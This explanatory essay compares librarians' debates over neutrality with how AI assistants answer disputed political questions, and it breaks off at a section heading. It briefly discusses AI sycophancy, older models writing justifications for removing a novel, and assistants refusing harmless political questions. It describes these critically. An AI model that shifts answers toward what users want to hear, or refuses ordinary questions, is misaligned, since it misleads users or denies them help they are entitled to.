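# Viewpoint neutrality and user customization in AI information assistants

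## How a librarian and an AI assistant answer a question

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that composes answers to users' questions. The companies that build assistants must decide how to treat competing positions on questions that divide the public. Viewpoint neutrality is the policy of treating those positions by the same standards, without favouring one because of its content. The companies must also decide how much answers may vary between users. Some of this variation comes from adaptation, which includes customization (changes the user requests through an instruction or a setting) and personalization (changes the system makes, without a specific request, based on what it has stored or inferred about the user). An assistant that adapts freely may give two people different accounts of the same dispute, but never adapting would serve many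 people badly.

Librarians worked on versions of these problems long before AI assistants existed. The comparison has become practical because, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of how AI platforms answer voters, Americans now routinely ask AI what they would once have asked a librarian, an election office or a search engine.

In February 2026, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 49% used a chatbot, 42% used one to search for information, and 13% used one to get news. Many people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot, since 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In a Pew survey that August, Haner (2026) found that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% said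 "rarely", so about a third got some news this way, compared with the 13% who said yes to a yes-or-no question six months earlier. Growth may explain a little of that gap, but the form of the question probably explains more.

Estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary even more widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for this purpose in mid-October. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy cite a figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, and attribute the spread to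 how pollsters ask. Van Green's question covered only current use of chatbots for one election; a question about any past use of any AI would include more people. A local news report on the same Pew survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), adds that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots this way, against 4% of older adults. Among these users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had met elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

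### The question at a reference desk

Someone might ask either a librarian or an AI assistant, "Have the tariffs helped the country?" A tariff is a tax on imports, and in the United States of 2026 "the tariffs" most likely means those that President Trump's administration has imposed since 2025. "Helped" could refer to factory jobs, shop prices, government revenue or bargaining power with other countries, and the same tariff can raise both revenue and prices. "The country" could mean the average household or the steel towns.

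A patron (a library user) brings this question to the desk. The librarian begins with a reference interview, a conversation to find out what the patron needs to know. The librarian typically starts with broad questions, such as what the patron would like to find out about the tariffs and how much detail they want. The patron may be a student with a paper due on steel, an importer who really wants the current rate on furniture, or someone trying to settle an argument, and each needs different material. A careful librarian restates the question before searching so that the patron can correct it, and does not need to ask how the patron votes. The librarian uses the interview to fit the answer to the patron, relying mostly on what the patron has just chosen to say.

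The librarian next searches the catalogue, which describes each item the library holds and gives its location. Works on the subject are listed under a heading such as "Tariff—United States", and libraries that use the Dewey system shelve them near the number 382.7. Cataloguers chose those headings, but other librarians had already made a larger choice through selection, which means deciding what to acquire or recommend based on quality and the community's needs. A branch with a small budget may own only one book on trade, so its patrons will find only one author's view of the subject there.

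A better-stocked shelf includes books that disagree about tariffs. Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative in Trump's first term, argues for them in *No Trade Is Free*, while the economist Douglas Irwin defends open trade in *Free Trade Under Fire*. Both wrote before the tariffs of 2025, so the librarian would also show the patron newspaper databases and official figures on prices and employment. The librarian can point out that one author held office, that one book is older, or that a table leaves out inflation, but the patron works out whether the tariffs helped. The librarian's influence lies in the library's purchases, the catalogue's search results and the choice of which books to show first.

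Two texts of the American Library Association (ALA), the main professional association for librarians in the United States, set the standard for how librarians answer questions. One of them, the *Library Bill of Rights* (1939, last amended in 2019), commits libraries to providing material "presenting all points of view on current and historical issues" and to not excluding works because of their creators' origin, background or views. Its current Article VII adds a right to privacy and confidentiality in library use.

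The second text, the American Library Association's *ALA Code of Ethics*, also dates from 1939 and addresses librarians themselves. It commits them to intellectual freedom (the right to seek, receive and discuss information from all points of view without restriction), to confidentiality, and to keeping personal beliefs from interfering with access to information. Librarians still disagree about whether these commitments amount to neutrality, and whether they should.

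### The question typed into an assistant

Much of an assistant's answer about tariffs depends on work that its developer finished months earlier. The assistant is built on a language model, a large neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and the usual arguments about trade. The developer makes its first choice about sources at this stage, when it decides which websites, books and languages to collect and what to filter out. If the collection holds far more writing by critics of tariffs than by their defenders, the model is likely to present the critics' arguments more fluently.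 The collection also stops at some date, so pretraining alone cannot supply last month's import prices.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and it may well follow a question about tariffs with five more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, an important part of which uses human ratings. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts such picks:

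P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to choose either. If answer A scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. In the last stage, the developer adjusts the assistant's weights so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

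Raters and the guidance they get influence how an assistant handles viewpoints. Suppose one answer about tariffs ends in a verdict and another sets out what economists and industries dispute. If raters reliably prefer the second, the assistant will learn to write that way for everyone. Developers also use AI models as raters, and then the choice depends on the written principles those models apply. Ratings can also push the assistant toward agreeing with the user. *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, links this tendency to training for user satisfaction.

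After training, the model's weights stay fixed while people use the assistant. Everything specific to a conversation reaches the model as text. The software combines this text into one long input before the model responds, and the user's question may be the shortest part of that input.

The system prompt usually comes first. The company places these instructions before every conversation, and users ordinarily do not see them. They may give the date, list the available tools, set a tone, and tell the model how to handle political subjects, for instance by withholding its own opinion on a disputed policy. The Future of Privacy Forum reproduces a passage from the system prompt for Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, that discourages flattery. A company can rewrite such a passage in an afternoon, which may change how the model answers the tariff question for every user.

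Custom instructions are requests that the user writes once and the software adds to each new conversation. Examples include "Keep answers under 150 words", "I have a degree in economics, skip the basics", and "give me the conservative case first". The software adds all of them to the model's input in the same way. It need not distinguish a request about length from a request about politics; any such distinction has to come from the model's training or the company's rules.

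Memory can customize answers without the user asking for it. According to the Center for Information Technology Policy, ChatGPT's memory draws on past conversations to tailor new answers, even when the user never told it to keep a particular fact. Someone who mentioned in March that her husband works at a steel mill might ask about tariffs in November and get an answer that opens with steel jobs. Even with memory off, models often still have access to the user's full name, approximate location and usage data.

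The Princeton researchers tested the effect on real accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections. They had 160 ChatGPT users send the same political questions, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?", twice with memory on and twice with it off. They repeated the questions in each setting because ChatGPT's wording changes from one run to the next. Beyond that ordinary variation, memory changed the political slant of the answers by a small amount, on average roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers call the analysis preliminary.

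Because this subject is so recent, the assistant will probably also search the web. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the software copies passages from some of them into the model's input. Each step involves a choice about sources. A query for "tariffs consumer prices 2026" brings back different pages from one for "tariffs manufacturing jobs 2026", so the results depend on how the model interprets "helped". The search engine's ranking then determines which pages appear near the top. Publishers that block AI crawlers may not appear at all, however good their reporting is.

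Then the model composes the answer, token by token, from this material. Assistants sometimes ask the user what "helped" means, but they can just as easily pick a meaning and go ahead. The answer might be four paragraphs saying that revenue is up, some prices are up, the effect on jobs is mixed, and economists are mostly critical. Someone could defend each of those statements and still object to their order, the space each one gets, or the lack of a paragraph on bargaining power. Kong made this objection to composed answers in general in *When Search Starts Answering*, an April 2026 opinion piece on AI in libraries. Kong argues that a reader cannot see which materials the system left out or how it ranked the rest, and that a partial view can come to feel settled. Kong grants that a result list was never perfectly neutral, but says it left most of the interpreting to the reader.

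### Structural differences

A librarian gives the patron several works that disagree, while an AI assistant starts by giving the user a single synthesized answer. That answer may come with links, and the user can always ask for the other side. The distinction is becoming less clear because some library search tools, such as Primo Research Assistant, now summarize articles and suggest themes, as Kong notes.

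A librarian and an AI assistant also differ in who writes what the reader sees. The library's books are by named authors, such as Lighthizer and Irwin, who can defend what they wrote. An assistant may quote these authors, but it writes the answer itself, and the answer appears under the name of the company's product.

Librarians and AI assistants also work on very different scales. The United States has roughly 9,000 public library systems, each of which selects for its own community, so one library's poor choice about trade books affects only that community. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, which means that more than 100 million people use one company's product.

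Many libraries delete the link between a patron and a book once the patron returns it, and a reference interview usually leaves no file. Assistants with memory, by contrast, tend to keep information by default until the user deletes it or changes a setting.

Public libraries get most of their money from taxes, mainly local ones. The companies that make the large AI assistants earn money from subscriptions, business customers and, in some cases, advertising. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, companies build personalization mainly because users want it, but they also know that it can lengthen sessions and make users more likely to buy something.

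Finally, the people who build assistants have no equivalent of librarians' professional body, the ALA. The ALA accredits master's programmes and maintains a common code, but it does not license librarians or punish those who break the code. AI companies write their own rules. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its rules for model behaviour as the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026.

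## What neutrality has meant in libraries

Librarians have argued for decades about what neutrality means. Dudley and Wright (2022), in *The Role of Multidimensional Library Neutrality in Advancing Social Justice*, point out that the word appears in neither the *Library Bill of Rights* nor the *ALA Code of Ethics*. The American Library Association (ALA) has no official definition, according to its *Final Report from the Intellectual Freedom and Social Justice Working Group* (2022), and its *Intellectual Freedom Manual* does not list the term in the glossary or index. Canadian librarians, by contrast, have a code that commits them "strictly" to neutrality, according to slides from the Ex Libris Association (2025).

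The founders of the ALA did not want neutral libraries. In 1876, most of them thought ordinary readers could not choose their own books well (Jaeger and Jennings-Roche, 2025, *Clarifying Intellectual Freedom, Neutrality, and Professional Expertise to Better Defend Libraries*). The association sent libraries lists of the exact titles to stock. Many librarians kept out the hugely popular Oliver Optic novels because they thought the books gave the poor too much hope of a better life. In 1928, the director of the St. Louis Public Library still said the public would be able to select its own reading only in "the far distant future".

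Library policy changed at the end of the 1930s. In 1938, some residents of Des Moines, Iowa, protested against Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and the library's director, Forrest Spaulding, drafted a statement of the right to read even offensive books in response. The ALA adopted it for the whole profession a year later. LaRue (2018) recounts this history in *Are libraries neutral?* and says the statement implied a principle of neutrality from the start.

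### Five policies under one name

Since then, librarians have used "neutrality" to mean at least five different policies. The table applies each one to a library whose patrons disagree about tariffs.

| Sense | What it asks of a library | In the dispute over tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Serve all patrons equally well, whatever they believe | Staff search as hard for a supporter of tariffs as for an opponent |
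| Institutional abstention | Take no side, as an organisation, in political disputes | The library board issues no statement on trade policy |
| Silence about one's own views | Keep personal opinions out of the service | The librarian does not reveal whether she thinks the tariffs helped |
| Non-endorsement | Hold or host material without vouching for it | Owning Lighthizer's book does not commit the library to his argument |
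| Breadth of the collection | Hold works from several sides of a dispute | Lighthizer and Irwin both stand on the shelf |

A library can follow one of these policies and ignore another. Some of the clearest examples come from librarians at religious colleges, who described their practice in a panel discussion, *Neutrality and Theological Libraries*. A librarian at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, talks openly to students about his faith. He also buys scholarship that criticises the church if the author and publisher have good reputations, so he maintains breadth without silence. At Union Presbyterian Seminary, a Pride flag hangs in the library's atrium, and the collection runs from very liberal to very conservative. A library could also do the reverse, with staff who never voice an opinion but buy from one side only.

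Official definitions tend to combine several policies. The Montana State Library, for instance, describes neutrality as impartial access to information across the ideological spectrum, without endorsement of particular viewpoints. Some critics would keep most of the practice but drop the word. John the Librarian (2018) argues in *What We Really Talk about When We Talk about Library Neutrality* that a place that welcomes everyone and has room for all views is a place of equality, and that "neutral" is the wrong word for it.

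### LaRue and Bourg in 2018

In February 2018, the president of the American Library Association, Jim Neal, asked a panel of librarians in Denver whether libraries are neutral. James LaRue, who then directed the association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, said yes. For him, neutrality means that libraries do not deny people service or try to silence them because of their backgrounds or beliefs. Libraries may still limit behaviour, so a patron who shouts at or punches others has to leave.

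LaRue argued that the principle requires a librarian to give out a hate group's contact details if a patron asks, because officials who decide which groups deserve a listing will lose the public's trust. Likewise, a library that lets Democrats book its meeting room must let Republicans book it too. He was less strict about collections, which he said rightly change with local demand, librarians' knowledge of new books, and expert consensus. A library that does not collect histories of the Holocaust therefore has no duty to buy books that deny it.

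Chris Bourg, director of libraries at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said libraries are not neutral. In her remarks, published in American Libraries' *Are Libraries Neutral?* (2018), she used the dictionary definition of neutrality as not supporting either side in a conflict. No library meets that standard, because a town that builds one has already taken a position on how to spend shared money. Stocking everything doesn't make a library neutral either, because keeping a book that some people want removed sides with those who want it kept. Bourg cited a 2016 national survey in which 51% of respondents would remove a book by a Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States, and 17% would remove one by an openly gay man. Archibald MacLeish had reached a similar view in 1940, when he was Librarian of Congress, that opening a library is a political act.

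Rick Anderson, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, observed that the two speakers had answered different questions. LaRue had asked whether libraries discriminate against patrons for their beliefs, while Bourg had asked whether a library can exist without taking positions. Both answers can be true, and LaRue himself had said in his speech that libraries have values and promote literacy and learning.

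Clarifying the terms still leaves some disagreement. Bourg ended by objecting to libraries that lend their legitimacy to people who deny the humanity of others. LaRue would rent those people a room, and Em Claire Knowles, who spoke on his side, insisted that giving a group access does not imply endorsing it. The two sides therefore disagree about non-endorsement, particularly whether people who see a group meeting in a library think better of it. Someone could investigate that with a survey, but in the published remarks the speakers argued it from principle.

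### The case for neutrality

Defenders of neutrality hold that patrons are the best judges of what they need to know. Douglas Foskett, a British librarian, quoted an older colleague making this point in his 1962 lecture *The Creed of a Librarian*, subtitled *No Politics, No Religion, No Morals*. On this view, patrons set the purpose of the search, and it is not the librarian's job to steer them elsewhere for their own good.

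Foskett wrote that during a reference interview the librarian "ought virtually to vanish as an individual person" and take on the reader's politics, religion and morals for as long as the enquiry lasts. The next reader may need the opposite, so he thought a good librarian changes with each one. Long extracts in HxLibraries' *The Curious Case of the Vanishing* show that he still wanted librarians to hold strong private convictions, because he thought a person without any could not enter into someone else's. He also expected librarians to use their own judgment when deciding what to buy, and approved of choosing good books over quackery and pornography.

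David Berninghausen, of the University of Minnesota, extended the argument from individual librarians to the profession. By 1972 a social responsibility movement inside the ALA wanted the association to take public positions on war, race and poverty. Berninghausen replied that librarians had no expertise in such matters, and that political commitment would compromise their duty to protect patrons' intellectual freedom. He wanted librarians to build collections "representing all points of view on controversial issues", whatever their own convictions. His argument about expertise works well for foreign policy but poorly for subjects librarians know about, such as literacy, copyright and the privacy of readers. The ALA never fully accepted his argument, and Jaeger and Jennings-Roche note that its policy manual contains a resolution against nuclear weapons.

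*Neutrality and Its Discontents* (2019), by John Wenzler, a librarian at California State University, East Bay, draws on the political philosophy of John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin. They held that a government should not favour one reasonable idea of the good life over others, since its citizens will never agree on one. A public library belongs to people who disagree in the same way, and all of them pay for it. Wenzler argued that a librarian who shares a patron's moral outlook can advocate her values and serve the patron at once. A conflict arises only when the patron's aims are "fundamentally at odds" with her own. She must then either use her position to impose her thinking or hold back, and neutrality requires her to hold back.

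In *ALAlienation*, a later essay, Wenzler recalls a 2015 conference session that led him to write about neutrality. The speakers had called library neutrality a fiction. A librarian in the audience then described a patron whose conservative politics disturbed her. She had kept her opinion to herself and found him what he wanted, and the audience approved. Wenzler wondered why people who admired a textbook case of neutrality were telling him that it was a myth. They probably rejected the idea that libraries as institutions should abstain from taking positions, but took it for granted that librarians should keep their opinions to themselves when helping patrons.

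Some defenders of neutrality add that librarians have particular reason to be careful because so many share a political outlook. Stanley Kurtz, a conservative commentator, reports in EPPC's *The Battle for the Soul of the Library* that 93% of political donors who listed their occupation as librarian on two online platforms gave to Joe Biden. Donors are more partisan than non-donors, so the figure overstates the profession's lean. It still suggests that if librarians followed their own judgement on political questions, their errors would not cancel out.

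These arguments strongly support equal access and the rule that librarians keep their own opinions to themselves at the reference desk. They offer much less support for the idea that a collection should give all sides equal weight, which neither Foskett nor LaRue believed. *The concept of neutrality* (Macdonald and Birdi, 2020) reviews a known weakness in the philosophical argument. Critics of Rawls object that a state built around individual choice has already decided against more communal ways of life. A library that treats reading as each patron's private business shares some of that preference for individual choice.

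### The case against it

In *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971), the American cataloguer Sanford Berman showed that a library can be biased even when its librarians express no opinion. He examined the Library of Congress subject headings, which most American libraries use, and found that many reflected the outlook of white, Christian, Western readers. Headings of the time included "Jewish question" and "Yellow peril". A patron who looked up either subject met a prejudice before opening any book, and a librarian who said nothing would have passed it on. In *Feminism and the Future of Library Discovery* (2015), Sadler and Bourg extend the point from library classification to Google's search algorithms.

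Buying habits can have a similar effect. LaRue conceded that five big publishers dominate public library collections, while authors self-publish more than three times as many titles each year, many of which offer the variety patrons want. Macdonald and Birdi cite a 1998 study which found that only twelve of the academic libraries it checked held more than half the titles in the *Alternative Press Index*, a guide to periodicals outside the mainstream.

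Berman was arguably appealing to neutrality, since he objected to the headings because they favoured one group's point of view. A fairer heading solves the problem in some cases, and librarians have replaced many of the terms he attacked. But a cataloguer has to file the book under something, and for some subjects every available term favours one side.

A more radical criticism is that neutrality supports the groups that existing arrangements already favour, because an institution that declines to challenge those arrangements helps to keep them in place. Emily Drabinski, a panellist in Denver who later became president of the ALA, said that people can treat white supremacists in the meeting room as one more viewpoint only if they are not the supremacists' targets. Emily Knox, a professor at the University of Illinois, added that a library that decides not to support Black Lives Matter has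 still made a decision, usually in favour of the status quo.

By 2021 this had become the position of the ALA's governing council. It adopted a resolution condemning white supremacy and fascism as "antithetical to library work" and stating that a misplaced emphasis on neutrality had upheld and encouraged white supremacy. Later that year the association added a ninth clause to its Code of Ethics, committing librarians to confronting inequity and advancing "racial and social justice". The council also asked a working group for alternatives to what it called neutrality rhetoric. The American Library Association report of 2022 sets out three: radical empathy, which puts marginalized people's safety and needs ahead of privileged people's comfort; care informed by an understanding of trauma; and cultural humility, a habit of questioning one's own assumptions about other people. Some librarians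 who sent in comments predicted disaster for the ALA, while others thought the change was the only way to save it.

Defenders of neutrality have several replies. LaRue says that when people try to get material removed, his office mostly uses viewpoint-neutral rules to protect books and displays about gay and transgender people, and that hateful groups occasionally benefit from the same rules. Without such rules, whoever holds local power would decide what a library offers, and many towns would have fewer of those books. Dudley and Wright ask who decides which party is the oppressor when librarians set out to confront oppression, and point out that the ninth clause sets no limit on the task. An essay from HxLibraries accepts that society shapes libraries but questions whether librarians, rather than library users, should be the agents of social progress.

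Dudley and Wright also answer part of the criticism by distinguishing professionals who believe they have no values that could affect their work from those who know their values and choose, for ethical reasons, not to impose them. They argue that the critics have attacked the arrogance of the first group and missed the principle of the second. The distinction is useful for a librarian helping a patron, but less useful for Berman's cataloguer, who may be fully aware of her own values and must still choose a word.

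The argument from power shows that abstaining has consequences, and Knowles, for one, agrees that librarians should never be indifferent to injustice. But it doesn't show that librarians would generally intervene on the right side. The ALA has ended up holding both positions, which The Scholarly Kitchen's *Revisiting Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (2024) calls incoherent because the association promises an impartial environment while blaming neutrality for encouraging fascism.

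### What librarians mean, and what vagueness has cost

Surveys and interviews provide a check on theorists' claims. For *Neutrality in public libraries*, Scott and Saunders (2021) surveyed public librarians about how they define neutrality. In their subtitle, they ask how the profession is defining one of its core values, a question that was still open 82 years after the *Library Bill of Rights*.

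Macdonald and Birdi interviewed seven librarians from public, academic and workplace libraries and compared their answers with the published debate. They sorted the views in each source into four conceptions of neutrality. The literature was polarised, with one favourable conception and three critical ones. In the interviews they also found an ambivalent view that was missing from the literature, in which neutrality is a value that matters in some situations and gets in the way in others. Seven interviews are too few to show how common this view is, but it fits the librarian in Wenzler's story.

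Jaeger and Jennings-Roche argue that the lack of a definition has done practical harm. In their account, neutrality began as a policy that collections should offer many perspectives instead of one. Librarians then extended it to the institution and its staff, until it meant that staff should keep quiet. They came to present themselves as experts in organising information who left patrons to evaluate it. Michael Harris, a critic of Berninghausen in the 1970s, thought this role appealed to librarians because it spared them conflict and freed them from responsibility for what patrons decided.

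Neutrality left librarians badly placed when organised campaigns to remove books from libraries spread across the United States. Supporters of a ban could say that neutral librarians had no business objecting to it. People spreading false claims could say that intellectual freedom protected those claims like any other view. And if librarians did not evaluate information, an angry parent's opinion of a book was worth as much as theirs. Jaeger and Jennings-Roche would keep neutrality only for building a collection with many viewpoints and refusing to endorse candidates.

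Their argument rests on history and logic. They do not compare libraries with precise policies to libraries with vague ones, so they cannot say how many bans better wording would have stopped. Campaigns backed by state legislatures would probably have won many of their fights anyway. Knowles does say that a clear, balanced collection policy may prevent challenges, which supports them on that narrower point.

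### Dangerous requests and false premises

Equal access and silence both require librarians to help patrons without judging them. In 1976 Robert Hauptman tested how far librarians would take this. He asked reference librarians at six public and seven academic libraries for information on making a small explosive device, and indicated that he wanted to know whether it could destroy an ordinary suburban house. None of the 13 librarians refused on ethical grounds.

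Others repeated the experiment with different requests. In 1989 Robert Dowd reported asking librarians how to prepare an illegal drug for use, and again nobody refused for ethical reasons. A Slovenian team later asked public libraries about suicide and other disturbing subjects and found staff largely willing to help.

Hauptman concluded that the librarians had given up their responsibility to society in favour of their role as suppliers of information. In his view, fear of becoming a censor does not excuse a professional from accountability for foreseeable harm. His sample was small, and he could not know what the librarians were thinking. Some may not have taken him seriously, and others may have reasoned that he could find the same encyclopedia unaided. Even so, 13 out of 13 is hard to attribute to chance, and the experiment exposes a gap in LaRue's rule, which limits behaviour but not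 speech and so does not cover a polite question about explosives.

False beliefs raise a different problem. Drabinski has described students who want sources that contradict an established scientific consensus. Critics quoted in Programming Librarian's *Are Libraries Neutral?* conclude that a librarian who stayed neutral would knowingly hand out disinformation. Dudley and Wright disagree, because they think a librarian can be neutral toward materials without being neutral toward the ideas in them. They think a collection should represent evolutionary biology well and include only enough on intelligent design for readers to learn what it claims and how little evidence it has.

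LaRue faced a harder case when a library director called him about a local group that had booked a room to show a film blaming vaccines for autism. The director feared that people might die. LaRue told him that his policies required him to allow the showing, but that the library could also invite doctors to speak, mount an exhibition on the evidence and leave reading lists in the room. Under this approach, the library still gives groups equal access to its rooms but no longer stays silent about what they present. It also depends on the film's audience coming back to hear the doctors. Jaeger and Jennings-Roche favor a stricter limit, and want the profession to state outright that intellectual freedom does not cover medical disinformation that could kill patrons.

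### Which senses carry over to an AI assistant

An assistant faces all of these requests, but it writes the material itself instead of pointing to a book somebody else published, as Hauptman's librarians could. If it helped, it would produce the instructions and then answer follow-up questions, which is a good reason for developers to train their models to refuse.

In 2023 an Iowa school district, facing a tight deadline under a new state law, used ChatGPT's answers to decide which books to remove. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab then ran an early test of how models behave when library principles are at stake. It asked five models of the time to write a short justification for taking Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* off a library's shelves as unsuitable for children. The researchers put the request to each model 55 times at different levels of randomness and read all 275 responses.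 In about 31% of responses the model complied outright, and in 44% it complied with hedging, for instance by suggesting another section of the library. Meta's Llama 2 70B consistently refused and cited the freedom to read. A smaller Llama model sometimes appealed to diversity and the duties of a caring librarian while recommending removal. These models are long out of date, so the numbers do not describe current assistants, but the responses illustrate how the same professional vocabulary can be used to argue for keeping a book or for removing it.

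**Equal access** carries over fairly well to AI assistants. A company can aim to give a supporter and an opponent of tariffs equally careful help, and an outsider can check by sending matching requests. One obstacle is that a trained refusal may depend on wording. In the Harvard test, the smaller Llama model refused much more often when the researchers wrote "minors" instead of "children", so two people with the same purpose could have received different service. Price can also limit access. Library cards are free, but companies usually reserve their strongest models or highest limits for subscribers.

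**Institutional abstention** applies to the company, which can decline to endorse candidates, much as a public library does. But it cannot plausibly abstain on laws about AI, because AI companies lobby on them. A user who asks whether the government should regulate these companies therefore gets an answer from a product made by one of them. Libraries also have a stake when a library tax is on the ballot, but everyone can see that stake, and the librarian does not write the patron's only briefing on the tax.

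A line in the system prompt can tell an assistant not to say which policy it prefers, but its summaries may still reflect leanings that the model picked up from its training text and its raters. When a librarian keeps quiet about their own views, the patron still reads what other people wrote, whereas an assistant's user reads a summary that the assistant wrote. An assistant that presents such a summary as plain fact comes close to the professional whom Dudley and Wright criticise for believing that he has no values to keep in check.

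Foskett's version of silence applies least well to AI assistants. His librarian could safely take up each reader's cause with enthusiasm, because that affected her search and not the contents of the books. An assistant writes its own answers, so if it took on each user's politics in the same way, it would change the content for each user. That would be sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear without new evidence or argument.

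Non-endorsement depends on the reader knowing who is speaking. An assistant can partly meet this condition by attributing differing claims to Lighthizer and Irwin, but an unattributed sentence such as "economists are mostly critical" is still the assistant's own assertion. The Harvard researchers knew they were reading an argument for removing the novel because they had asked for one, but a school board member who received the same paragraph by email might well take it for a professional assessment.

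**Breadth of the collection** is the part of library neutrality that a single answer matches least well. Drabinski reminded the Denver audience that a library that buys 45 copies of one bestseller cannot spend the same money on poetry, and a 300-word answer is far more limited than a library budget. A patron looking for Lighthizer on the shelf also sees Irwin a few books along, whereas an assistant's user sees Irwin only if the answer includes him or the user thinks to ask.

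LaRue accepts that local demand tilts what a library holds. Conservative towns, he said, will probably end up with more Ann Coulter than Al Franken. An assistant could tilt toward each user in the same way, but colleagues and neighbours would not see its answers as they see a library's shelves, so they could not notice an imbalance and correct it. A library student who commented on LaRue's speech described doing this at work, where she found an election display made up of liberal books in an area that usually votes conservative. She spoke to her manager and added conservative titles to even it out.

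## What a viewpoint-neutral AI answer would be

An AI assistant gives one answer instead of a shelf of books, so its developer needs to define what a neutral answer to a question like "Have the tariffs helped the country?" would contain. Researchers and companies have proposed several definitions, which call for different answers to hard questions.

### Rival definitions

The simplest policy is to decline political questions. A refusal is easy to understand and takes no side in its wording. But in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a 2025 position paper, Fisher, Appel and colleagues write that refusals frustrate users, especially when the assistant mistakes a harmless question for a dangerous one, and may keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Someone who asks where to register to vote needs practical help, and an assistant that refuses in order to stay out of politics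 fails them. Refusals can also favour one side, even if each looks neutral on its own, when an assistant declines to criticise one party's candidate but readily criticises the other's.

Another policy gives each side equal space. This works fairly well for whether to raise tariffs, since both camps have serious advocates, but badly for whether vaccines cause autism, because half the answer would go to a claim that large studies have contradicted. Presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one is called false balance. Something similar can happen with moral questions. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions that they thought deserved direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced, presented several viewpoints on 69% of them. That percentage is rough, because another model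 did the labelling and a small human check reached only 75% agreement.

Dividing space according to the evidence avoids false balance about vaccines. It also settles part of the tariff question, because statistics can show whether import prices rose, but not whether higher prices are worth paying to keep steel jobs. The rule works worst on questions such as whether abortion should be legal, where people who accept the same medical facts disagree about the moral status of a fetus. Somebody also has to weigh the evidence, and librarians have their own methods for judging sources. Accuracy is also not enough. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a writer can mislead with true statements by leaving out key facts or picking unusual examples, and that even very biased media rarely lie outright.

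A company can test for neutrality without judging the dispute by comparing how its assistant treats mirrored requests. For example, it can ask for an essay in favour of tariffs and another against them, then check whether both are equally thorough and hedged. This test works badly when requests mirror each other only in grammar. An assistant has good reason to treat "argue that vaccines cause autism" differently from "argue that they don't". Fisher and colleagues suggest that an assistant should express similar sentiments when asked how it feels about Trump and Obama, but the two presidents have different records, and matching sentiments would imply that they deserve the same assessment. An assistant could also pass the test by writing equally poor essays for both sides.

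Some people would prefer an assistant that never changes anyone's political opinions. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several language models made people across the political spectrum more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The effect was up to two percentage points, although the researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone. A developer could probably remove that effect in training by penalising every shift in voting intentions, but Stray argues that the resulting model would hide good evidence, or even lie, to keep people from changing their minds.

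### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his definition on Wikipedia's policy of writing from a "neutral point of view". Under that policy, the main participants in a dispute should be able to read an article and agree that it presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits, even if they disagree with each other. Stray proposed testing this with a survey, by showing an answer to people on each side and asking them whether it fairly includes their view.

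Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the idea precise. For a question *x* and a possible answer *y*, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that two opposed groups give the answer. The answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

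y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

They call this the point of maximum equal approval. Suppose a company has three drafts of an answer about tariffs and surveys supporters and opponents.

| Draft | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap in points | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 30 | Yes |
| B | 55% | 55% | 0 | No |
| C | 62% | 60% | 2 | Yes |

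Draft B is perfectly balanced, but both groups prefer C, so the company rules out B before comparing gaps. It keeps A because no other draft does as well with supporters. It then chooses C, whose gap is much smaller than A's. If it had looked only at the gap, it would have chosen B and left both groups less satisfied.

Researchers can also measure imbalance by the ratio of the two approval rates, or choose the answer with the highest approval from whichever group likes it less. Both methods give C here. In theory, if the frontier is continuous and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does, all three methods give the one point where both sides approve equally.

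Equality can substantially reduce overall approval, however. If 90% of supporters and 59% of opponents approved of a fourth draft, all three methods would still select C, even though its approval would be 28 points lower among supporters and only one point higher among opponents. Stray and colleagues accept that some situations may call for a different weighting.

They justify equal approval by drawing on research on conflict, in which a mediator stays neutral so that both sides keep trusting the process. They would rather have one source that opposing sides both trust than a separate source for each. They don't think every AI system must be neutral, and see a place for systems that argue for a cause.

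### What 7,434 Americans approved of
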